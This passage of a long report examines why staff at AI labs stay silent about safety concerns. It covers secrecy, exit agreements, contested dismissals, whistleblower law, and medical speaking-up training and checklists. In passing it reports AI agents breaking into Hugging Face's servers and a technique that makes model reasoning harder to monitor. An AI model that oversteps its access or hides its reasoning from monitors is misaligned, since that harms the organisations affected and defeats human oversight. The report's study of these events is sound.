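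Coxon also fits only part of the definition of a junior. He was new and low in rank, and he gave up his unvested shares. But few people have three years' experience of pretraining at leading labs, and another company would probably hire him. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, so someone without a senior title can get a great deal of attention. But his case doesn't show what would happen to an evaluator with ordinary skills and a visa to protect who wanted to raise a concern and keep her job.

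Some of the 1,300 people who signed the July letter were probably junior. A breakdown of the signatures by rank would be better evidence of whether junior dissenters are scarce than any of the famous cases. If juniors signed at the same rate as seniors in the same lab, they were not too frightened to take a public position as part of a group. A much lower rate could reflect either fear or a lack of concern.

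### Why the cases can't give a rate of silence

All these cases came to light because somebody spoke. To work out how common silence is, one would also need to know how many people had a concern and kept it to themselves. The number of public cases is

public cases = N × v × q

where N is the number of people with a serious concern, v is the share of them who speak up at all, and q is the share of those whose objection becomes public. Suppose there are ten public cases. Perhaps 50 people had concerns, 80% of them spoke up, and a quarter of those objections became public. Or perhaps 1,000 people had concerns, only 5% spoke up, and a fifth of those became public. Silence would be 20% in one lab and 95% in the other, with the same headlines.

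The press also makes stars look braver than they are. Suppose 100 star researchers and 1,000 juniors have concerns, and 20% of each group speak up, which is 20 stars and 200 juniors. If newspapers report half of the stars' objections but only 1% of the juniors', readers will hear about ten stars and two juniors. They may conclude that juniors are afraid, although both groups spoke up at the same rate.

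Successful objections are also easy to miss. When an evaluator asks for three more days and gets them, nobody resigns and no journalist reports it. Public cases therefore make speaking up look more futile than it is. They also leave out the times when an evaluator says nothing, the launch goes ahead and no harm follows.

Academic studies that start from public controversies have the same problem. Frimpong, for instance, discusses the departures of prominent ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI. Such cases can show how a warning loses influence inside a company, but not how many people never gave one.

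To measure silence, researchers would have to identify problems first and then find the people who knew about them. An outside assessor with access to a lab's records could list every dangerous-capability test the lab had cut short in the past year, work out who knew at the time, and ask each of them in confidence whom they had told. The assessor would also have to ask whether they had thought cutting the test short mattered.

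## Secrecy, contracts and dismissals

Public disputes leave out the researchers who stayed silent, and secrecy may be one reason they did. Labs hide much of their work from outsiders and some of it from their own staff. A researcher may therefore be unable to see a problem clearly or discuss it with anyone who could confirm it. If she does describe it, she may risk being fired or sued.

### How secrecy stops a concern

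Labs often divide sensitive projects so that each team sees only its own part. The invented evaluator might receive a model and a deadline but not the original test plan, and so never form a concern. Or she might suspect a problem because the new model answers differently from the last one, but not be allowed to find out what changed in training. If she thinks she needs solid data before speaking up, she will keep waiting, because the lab won't show it to her.

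Secrecy also makes it harder to raise a doubt with a colleague. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that under OpenAI's practice of "information tenting", staff developing the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Under such a rule, two people with the same doubt may never find out, and pluralistic ignorance can last much longer than in an open office.

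Outside experts are even harder to consult. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff rely on "close collaboration with outside experts" to work out how to deal with new risks. OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before, and two of them say this was partly for talking to such experts.

Small project groups also make anonymous reporting less safe. If 400 people know that a team skipped a test, any of them could have written an unsigned complaint about it, but if only eight know, each is a one-in-eight suspect even before anyone checks message logs. In the cost-benefit model, an anonymous channel helps by lowering r, the chance of retaliation, but it will lower r much less for someone in a very small group.

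Companies look for the source when a secret gets out. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for leaking. An investigator may struggle to tell whether a researcher's long messages to an outside expert were requests for advice or leaks, so even researchers who have leaked nothing have reason to send fewer such messages.

### Why labs keep secrets

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so a lab that cares about safety should limit how many people can access them. Test results can also be dangerous, because a detailed record of what a model got right about a biological weapon might help somebody build one. Someone can also reveal an expensive training method to a rival in one conversation.

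Leaks sometimes damage safety work directly. In September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source, and write that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree to limits on such designs. Some confidentiality may also encourage people to speak, since few would admit a serious doubt in a meeting if they expected it to reach the press.

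These are good reasons to hide weights, training methods and hazardous details, but much weaker reasons to hide a test's length from a lab's own evaluators. Knowing that a test ran for six days instead of three weeks would be of little use to a thief. Harmless facts can't always be separated from sensitive ones, because explaining why a missing run matters may reveal how the model did on the other runs. But a lab could let staff see how long each test was meant to take without giving them the weights.

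### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign. Vested equity is equity an employee has already earned, so those who refused could lose pay for past work. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the equity sales it organised, which were almost their only chance to turn equity into cash.

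Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI had left. *OpenAI exodus* recounts that one of them, Jan Leike, publicly accused the company of neglecting safety and starving his team of resources. Altman responded to the Vox article the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign many papers without reading every clause, but it made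 his account harder to believe.

Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

The clause could keep people quiet even if, as Altman said, OpenAI had never used the power. It silenced people who no longer had a boss to fear and should have been among the freest to speak. Because former employees couldn't mention the agreement, junior staff had no way of knowing why their former colleagues said so little, and could easily have assumed that people who left had no serious complaints.

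### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using people's vested equity against them. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked for a culture that let staff criticise their company publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.

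Their most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. A company could still reasonably object that an employee may be wrong about the danger or about whether the process has failed, and that publication can't be undone.

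The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that seven of the 13 signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous. All four who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Only one of the seven named signatories still worked at a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. This pattern is consistent with current staff fearing retaliation, though 13 volunteers can't show how common that fear was.

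OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Two years later, by Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on controlling the pace of AI development. The end of the exit agreements may have made them more willing to sign, but so may the lower risk of signing alongside many others.

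### What happened when states limited secrecy agreements

The best causal evidence on secrecy contracts comes from ordinary workplaces. California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. To study the laws' effects, the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. They compared changes in reviews where the laws applied with changes elsewhere.

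After the laws passed, average ratings fell by about 5% relative to the comparison group. People who posted negative reviews also became less likely to hide details about themselves. The agreements seem to have deterred complaints, including some that reviewers could have made anonymously.

A fall of 5% is small for any one employer, but it could reflect quite a lot of silence. Suppose the average rating was 3.5 stars out of five, so that it fell by 0.175. If the whole fall came from newly willing reviewers who each gave one star, their share of all reviews, x, would satisfy

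3.5(1 − x) + 1x = 3.325

so x = 0.07, or 7% of reviews. If they gave two stars, the share would be about 12%.

The comparison assumes that ratings would have changed the same way everywhere without the laws. That could be wrong, because the laws followed the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, and workers in those three states may have become more willing to complain even without them.

The study is fairly good evidence that secrecy contracts keep people quiet, but poor evidence of how many warnings about dangerous models they suppress. A Glassdoor reviewer warns strangers about a bad workplace and can usually do so without revealing technical secrets. The evaluator wants to warn someone who can change a decision, and the laws in the study would not free her to describe a confidential test. The agreements might silence lab staff more than other workers, because lab staff have more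 money at stake. Or a change in the law might help lab staff less, because so much of what they know would stay secret.

### Dismissals with two explanations

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

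Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine what happened, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR and gave him this reason only verbally.

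Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three write in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, and reported it within minutes.

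OpenAI, however, said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company says all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

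OpenAI had already had a dispute of this kind with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024. He says human resources had warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes his claim that managers told him the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and press reports at the time said the company suspected him of leaking.

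In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a product policy executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out that almost nobody can prove whether the dismissal was retaliation.

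Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, shows that a company can enforce a promise of silence years later. She signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. After she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it because of that agreement, without deciding whether the book was true. Meta called the book a mixture of old and false claims, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She says the dismissal was retaliation for reporting sexual harassment. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Her complaints were mostly about how a social media company behaved, so only the contract is relevant to AI labs.

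The best-known older case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions for doing so, and wrote that if they weren't met she would arrange a date to leave. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. Colleagues could read the paper and much of the correspondence, and many protested publicly. Both sides largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how to judge it, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2026 didn't know what the three researchers had supposedly done.

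### What colleagues can infer

The day after the October dismissals became public, Curi wrote that OpenAI had signalled a limit to the dissent it would tolerate. OpenAI had not accused anyone of dissent, but junior staff could easily draw the same inference, and they have little information to check it against.

Some of the known facts suggest retaliation. Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outsiders who were examining an embarrassing incident, and Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing. Other facts make retaliation less likely. OpenAI did not dismiss the 394 employees who signed the July letter. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent evaluators, but in November it announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company.

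A junior colleague doesn't have to believe the three researchers to become more cautious. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes people for raising concerns. She thinks dismissals like these would be three times as likely at a company that does, so she raises her estimate to 25%. If such a company would punish her own complaint 40% of the time and a fair company only 2% of the time, her risk of retaliation changes as follows:

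before: 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058

after: 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.115

Her risk has roughly doubled, even though she still thinks the company is probably telling the truth. Even a justified dismissal can therefore silence people who can't see the justification.

Companies have some good reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly. A former employee is entitled to privacy and may sue, and describing what somebody leaked could leak it again. A lab could still give the dismissed person its reasons in writing, which she would then be free to publish. It could also make its rules clear beforehand. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and they urge the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees who know the rules can follow them without avoiding outsiders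 altogether.

To find out whether a dismissal was retaliation, an investigator would have to compare it with how the company treated employees who handled information the same way but never criticised the company. Only someone with access to personnel files could make that comparison.

### What the law protects

Three measures deal specifically with people who report dangers from AI.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
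|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Workers, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | Whistleblower protection in force since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill that Congress has not passed |

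SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

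SB 53 covers the evaluator's job because she assesses dangerous capabilities. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and a shortened test shows only that the lab doesn't know how dangerous its model is. She might do better to argue that the lab had broken its own safety framework, which the act requires large developers to follow, but that would work only if the framework were precise enough to show a breach. SB 53 might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law.

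SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A vague claim that it had lost trust in her might not be enough. She would still have to sue a very rich employer, and someone whose visa depends on the job may not be able to wait for the result.

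The EU protects more kinds of people, including job applicants and contractors, whatever their role in assessing risk. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a badly shortened test might breach it. But the EU's protection works through member states' laws, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

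Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let employees complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and it would stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protection as a set of proposals in August 2026, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed any since. The prospects for AI legislation were poor that autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

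### Dangers that break no law

Most older whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for using whistleblower protection to counter the secrecy surrounding companies' algorithms. Her main concern is discrimination, which is often already illegal.

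Much of what worries lab staff isn't illegal. A company may be free to launch a model after a weak test, give its safety team too little computing power, or build a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity and so don't cover many such concerns. Those protections may not have covered Beiermeister's objections to "adult mode" either, since a company can lawfully launch a product that its own policy staff think unwise.

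SB 53 and the federal bill would each close part of the gap by protecting reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a law. SB 53 does so only for a narrow group of staff and only for very large disasters. The federal bill sets no minimum for deaths or damage, but an employee would still need to point to a "substantial and specific" danger, and doubts about an unfinished test are seldom specific. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written to advise California's governor before SB 53 passed, lists clear whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent.

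Protecting more kinds of concerns could invite abuse, because nearly any disagreement at a lab can be described as a safety concern. An employee facing dismissal for poor work could file a report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. A broad right to publish would also put real secrets at risk. Lawmakers could limit that risk by protecting a wider range of concerns without protecting every way of disclosing them. A researcher who honestly believed that a test was too short could have the right to show the results to a regulator in confidence, while her employer kept the right to dismiss her for giving them to a rival.

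## Trials of challenge protocols and speaking-up training

The law can protect a junior only after she has reported a danger. Airlines and hospitals have also tried to make it easier to speak up in the moment, by training juniors to use agreed wording when they challenge a senior. Most trials of this training have been small, and few checked whether anyone spoke up more at work. Some hospitals have instead changed surgical routines so that the senior must ask for concerns, and researchers have followed many thousands of patients to see whether this reduces harm.

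### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had begun his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, the captain said firmly that it was, and nobody in the cockpit pressed the point. After this and other accidents in which crew members only hinted at a problem, airlines began training captains to listen to their crews and junior crew members to be more insistent when they raised concerns, which became known as crew resource management.

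Medicine took up the idea later. In an article for MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation, the anaesthetist Michael Moneypenny writes that the term "authority gradient" first appeared in healthcare in *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 American report. The report estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in the United States.

A structured challenge protocol is agreed wording or an agreed sequence of steps for questioning a senior's decision, ending in a right to stop or escalate. The table applies four techniques to the same emergency, in which an anaesthetist keeps trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level falls. The sample wording is illustrative.

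| Technique | Steps | What a trainee might say |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule | Challenge, challenge again, then act to stop it | "Her oxygen is at 80%. Should we go back to the mask?" Then: "It's still falling. We need to stop." Then she calls another consultant. |
| CUS | Concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue | "I'm concerned about her oxygen. I'm uncomfortable with another attempt. This is a safety issue." |
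| PACE | Probe, alert, challenge, emergency | "Have you seen her oxygen level?" Then: "Another attempt could injure her brain." Then: "I don't think we should try again." Then: "Stop. I'm calling for help." |
| Advocacy-inquiry | State what you see and think, then ask for the other person's view | "Her oxygen is falling, and I think another attempt will make it worse. How do you see it?" |

The two-challenge rule helps people who object once and then give in, as many of Sydor's trainees did before transfusing the Jehovah's Witness. PACE starts with a question, which suits a junior who would find an open objection rude, but a hurried senior may answer it and carry on. Advocacy-inquiry makes that less likely because the junior gives her reason before she asks. CUS works best if the whole team has learned it, because everyone then recognises "I'm uncomfortable" as a signal and not just a remark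 about the speaker's feelings.

CUS and advocacy-inquiry are ways to phrase a concern, and neither covers what the junior should do if the senior refuses. MDDUS lists a longer version, CUSS, which adds "stop", but a junior who says "stop" may not be able to make the senior stop. In a real case Moneypenny describes, a medical student told two surgeons that they were operating on the wrong side. They ignored her and removed the healthy kidney, and the patient died a month later. She needed someone to call who could overrule the surgeons. In the cost-benefit model, a script makes speaking less awkward, but only a right to stop or escalate does much to raise p, the chance that speaking changes the decision.

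Seniors may not see the need for a protocol. Moneypenny cites a 2011 American study in which every senior surgeon believed juniors could question their decisions, but only 55% of juniors agreed.

### A workshop for experienced anaesthetists

In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) reported a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, with 71 practising specialist anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. A group of 35 took the workshop before a simulated operation, and the other 36, the control group, took it afterwards. During the operation, each anaesthetist had a reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no significant difference to what they did on any of the three occasions.

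If about half of the anaesthetists would have spoken up anyway, a trial of this size could reliably detect only an improvement of at least about 33 percentage points. A dramatic effect is therefore unlikely, but a smaller, useful one is still possible. The participants were also not juniors, so they were closer in rank to the people they had to challenge and had more established habits.

When the researchers discussed the simulation with them afterwards, the anaesthetists most often named five hurdles:

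- uncertainty about the issue
- stereotypes of other people on the team
- familiarity with the person
- respect for the person's experience
- the repercussions they expected

Only the last of these is clearly fear of retaliation. Training in what to say doesn't help someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong. The anaesthetists also named things that helped them to speak, including certainty about the consequences, a second opinion and a set form of words. Familiarity with a colleague was on both lists, so it apparently makes a challenge easier for some people and harder for others.

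### Virtual practice at two colleges

In 2022 Canadian researchers tested whether practice on a computer would help students, who have had less time to form habits. They randomised 52 second-year respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta. The students' course covered speaking up and CUS, and about half of them also played a simulation in which they treated a patient with severe asthma. They could finish the simulation only by using CUS to persuade the doctor to give the right care.

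About two weeks later, each student entered a staged emergency in which an anaesthetist was making a third attempt to insert a breathing tube. The anaesthetist ignored the student's first challenge and answered the second by claiming responsibility for whatever happened. A student had to make three clear and direct challenges within three minutes to succeed. The researchers discarded the first two students' results because the actor had departed from the script.

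Of the students who had practised on the computer, 18 of 23 (78%) succeeded, compared with 19 of the 27 others (70%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +32 percentage points, so the practice may have helped a lot or not at all. It did seem to teach the vocabulary, though learning the words may not make students more likely to stop a doctor. At one college, all nine students who had practised used some part of CUS, compared with six of the 11 who hadn't.

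Results differed far more between the two colleges than between the two groups. At one college, 19 of 20 students succeeded (95%), compared with 18 of 30 (60%) at the other. Students at the more successful college also took less time, averaging 70 seconds compared with 89, and asked fewer questions.

The researchers hadn't expected this, so they asked staff at both colleges why it had happened. At the more successful college, one instructor often ran simulations and had encouraged students from the start of the programme to challenge authority. Nobody at the other college had played this role. The researchers suggest that this instructor's mentoring caused the difference between the colleges, and compare speaking up to skills that students learn much better one to one than in a class.

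The researchers offer that explanation as conjecture and call their evidence for it anecdotal. They looked for a cause only after seeing the result, and because they studied one college of each kind, any other difference between the two could have produced the gap. The colleges may have admitted different students or taught airway emergencies differently. Students had also been told that the study aimed to improve speaking up, and those with a mentor who cared about it may have been quicker to guess what the researchers wanted to see. A proper test would appoint mentors at a random half of, say, 20 colleges.

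### Errors that nobody noticed

About six months after the virtual practice, 34 of the students returned for a second scene. While they checked a ventilator, a doctor inserting a line into the patient's artery broke the rules of sterility three times, more obviously each time. He wore the wrong gloves, then laid the line on a pad that wasn't sterile, and finally threw it into a rubbish bin, took it out and carried on.

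The virtual practice again made no detectable difference. Nine of the 16 students who had it made a successful challenge, as did ten of the 18 who did not. Only three of the 34 used any part of CUS. The others may have forgotten it, or it may have seemed too dramatic for a scene in which the patient was stable.

Many of the students who said nothing apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong. Five identified the gloves as a breach, six identified the pad and 15 identified the bin. On the recordings, some seemed to look straight at the doctor as he broke the rules. Afterwards they couldn't remember it, although almost all understood why it was wrong once somebody told them. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task miss something unexpected in plain view.

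A count of people who kept quiet can therefore mix silence with failure to notice:

share who challenge = share who notice × share of those who then speak

If 60% of a group notice a problem and 90% of those speak up, 54% will challenge the doctor, the same share as in a group where 90% notice and 60% of those speak up. Assertiveness training could help the second group considerably but would do little for the first, who need to know where to look.

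### Smaller and uncontrolled trials

*Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) was smaller still, following 22 beginners through a week of simulations. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a teaching session on speaking up. Both groups' scores for speaking up rose over four scenarios, with no significant interaction between group and time, so there was no clear sign that the extra session changed how much trainees improved. With 11 people in each group, a comparison of final scores could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a single lesson. The session may have had a more lasting effect on attitudes. At follow-up, trainees who had attended it scored higher on assertiveness, while the others had returned almost to their starting scores.

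In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues reported that 40 anaesthesia residents challenged senior physicians better in a simulation after a debriefing that taught them the two-challenge rule. All 40 had the debriefing, so there was no control group. The beginners in the later trial improved with or without a special lesson, so Pian-Smith's residents might also have improved just because it was their second scenario.

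Training did seem to work in other trials, including the one by Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes a Swiss trial by Weiss and colleagues, in which nurses and residents who took a course in assertiveness were more likely to speak up afterwards than those who took a general course in teamwork. This is a demanding comparison, because both groups received training and attention. These results may differ from Raemer's because trainees learn to challenge others more easily than specialists with settled habits do, but the trials are so small that chance could explain much of the disagreement.

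Researchers also disagree about what a good challenge sounds like. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians made deliberate errors in a simulated birth, and team members with less authority mostly challenged them indirectly. Training usually teaches people to challenge directly. A midwife who calmly suggests a different instrument may prevent the error without frightening the mother, yet a trial that counts only direct challenges would record that she failed to challenge it. However, the senior may not realise that an indirect challenge is an objection, which was also the risk with the surgical residents' questions.

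### Confidence, behaviour and the reviews

Courses in speaking up usually make people feel more confident, but less so about challenging their seniors. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of measures to encourage speaking up in healthcare and found most of the results inconclusive. In a Korean study, medical students became more confident about pointing out colleagues' errors but not those of senior doctors. American nursing students also gained confidence, but found it just as hard as before to speak to people with more authority. If authority is what keeps people quiet, a course could raise average confidence without making anyone more willing to challenge their seniors.

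Trials of speaking-up training sometimes measure behaviour other than speaking up. Another study in the review gave new doctors lectures adapted from aviation and a discussion in which senior physicians recalled their own difficulties in speaking up as juniors. The doctors' knowledge and attitudes improved, but their behaviour did not. However, the researchers assessed behaviour by watching the doctors break bad news to patients and families, which is very different from correcting a consultant.

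One American medical school required students on hospital placements to speak up and try to correct one situation. All of them did, but 86% found it difficult and 12 students reported negative reactions. A requirement can evidently get students to speak up at least once, but it doesn't protect them from negative reactions.

Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses*, sorted 21 studies by the kind of result they measured. All 21 measured what nurses had learned, which includes attitudes and skills. Only two measured the effect on nurses' behaviour, and none measured patient outcomes.

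*Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) appears to be the latest meta-analysis of this training. It pooled nine studies with 804 participants and found that trained nurses and nursing students scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on speaking-up behaviour than untrained ones (95% interval 0.14 to 1.03). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant would score higher than about 72% of untrained ones, or only 56% at the lower end of the interval. Nurses also spoke up about errors 38% of the time before training and 78% afterwards, but that comparison has no control group and the first figure is very uncertain (interval 14% to 68%).

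This is the most favourable result for training, and it is hard to reconcile with Raemer's. The nurses may have had longer courses, since Chen and colleagues stress adequate training time and a mix of teaching methods. Their review also covers many kinds of test, and nurses who challenge an actor the week after a course may not do the same with a surgeon a year later.

The review's abstract describes marked changes in attitudes and confidence after training, but a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that neither improved significantly. The two accounts may differ partly because nurses improved on their own earlier scores but did not clearly score higher than a control group.

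Two more recent reviews add only a little. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a randomised trial of hygiene training for 85 Swiss operating-theatre staff. Those who practised in simulations reported more willingness to speak up than those who watched videos, but psychological safety did not improve significantly in either group. *Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety*, a systematic review from 2026, links simulation to better communication and teamwork, but it covers a much wider range of skills than challenging a senior.

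### Checklists and the senior who has to ask

Speaking-up training relies on the junior person to interrupt. A surgical checklist instead requires the whole team to pause at fixed points, introduce themselves and discuss possible problems, which gives a nurse with a concern a natural moment to raise it. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist also covers matters such as the patient's identity and antibiotics.

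In the StOP? briefing, developed in Switzerland, the lead surgeon pauses the operation for 30 to 90 seconds to tell the team the current status, the next objectives and the possible problems. The surgeon then invites questions and concerns, the step that the question mark stands for. The encouraging surgeon in Barzallo Salazar's experiment followed a similar script, but StOP? is used in real operations.

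All three studies in the table compared patients before and after a hospital adopted the measure.

| Study | Hospitals | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, 2009 | 8 in eight countries | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11% and 7% |
| Checklist, 2014 | 101 in Ontario | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| StOP? briefing, 2021 | 4 surgical centres | 1.6% and 1.1% | Wound infections: 9.8% and 9.6% |

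*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) covered hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, with more than 7,600 patients, according to The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*. Deaths fell by nearly half. After this first result, hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use checklists, which allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared about 109,000 procedures in the three months before adoption with 106,000 in the three months after. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but an effect as large as the one in 2009 is very unlikely. Complications among children in the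 province were also practically unchanged.

David Urbach, who led the Ontario research, suggested one reason in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. Hospitals that choose to use a checklist may have motivated staff, he said, but a mandate may not get the same result. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the findings, doubted that hospitals were using the list as consistently as they claimed, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

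Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the first eight hospitals after they adopted it. Wider reviews haven't settled whether checklists make surgery safer. Gillespie, Chaboyer and Thalib (2014), in *Effect of using a safety checklist on patient complications after surgery*, linked checklists to fewer complications. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found inconsistent improvement across 25 studies, only two of them randomised.

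A checklist also depends on the cooperation of the senior person it is meant to restrain. In a study that Jones and colleagues describe, nurses and anaesthetists said in a survey that a checklist made them feel more able to speak up and that they faced no barriers to doing so. In interviews, however, staff described intimidation and said that teams used the checklist only when the surgeon supported it.

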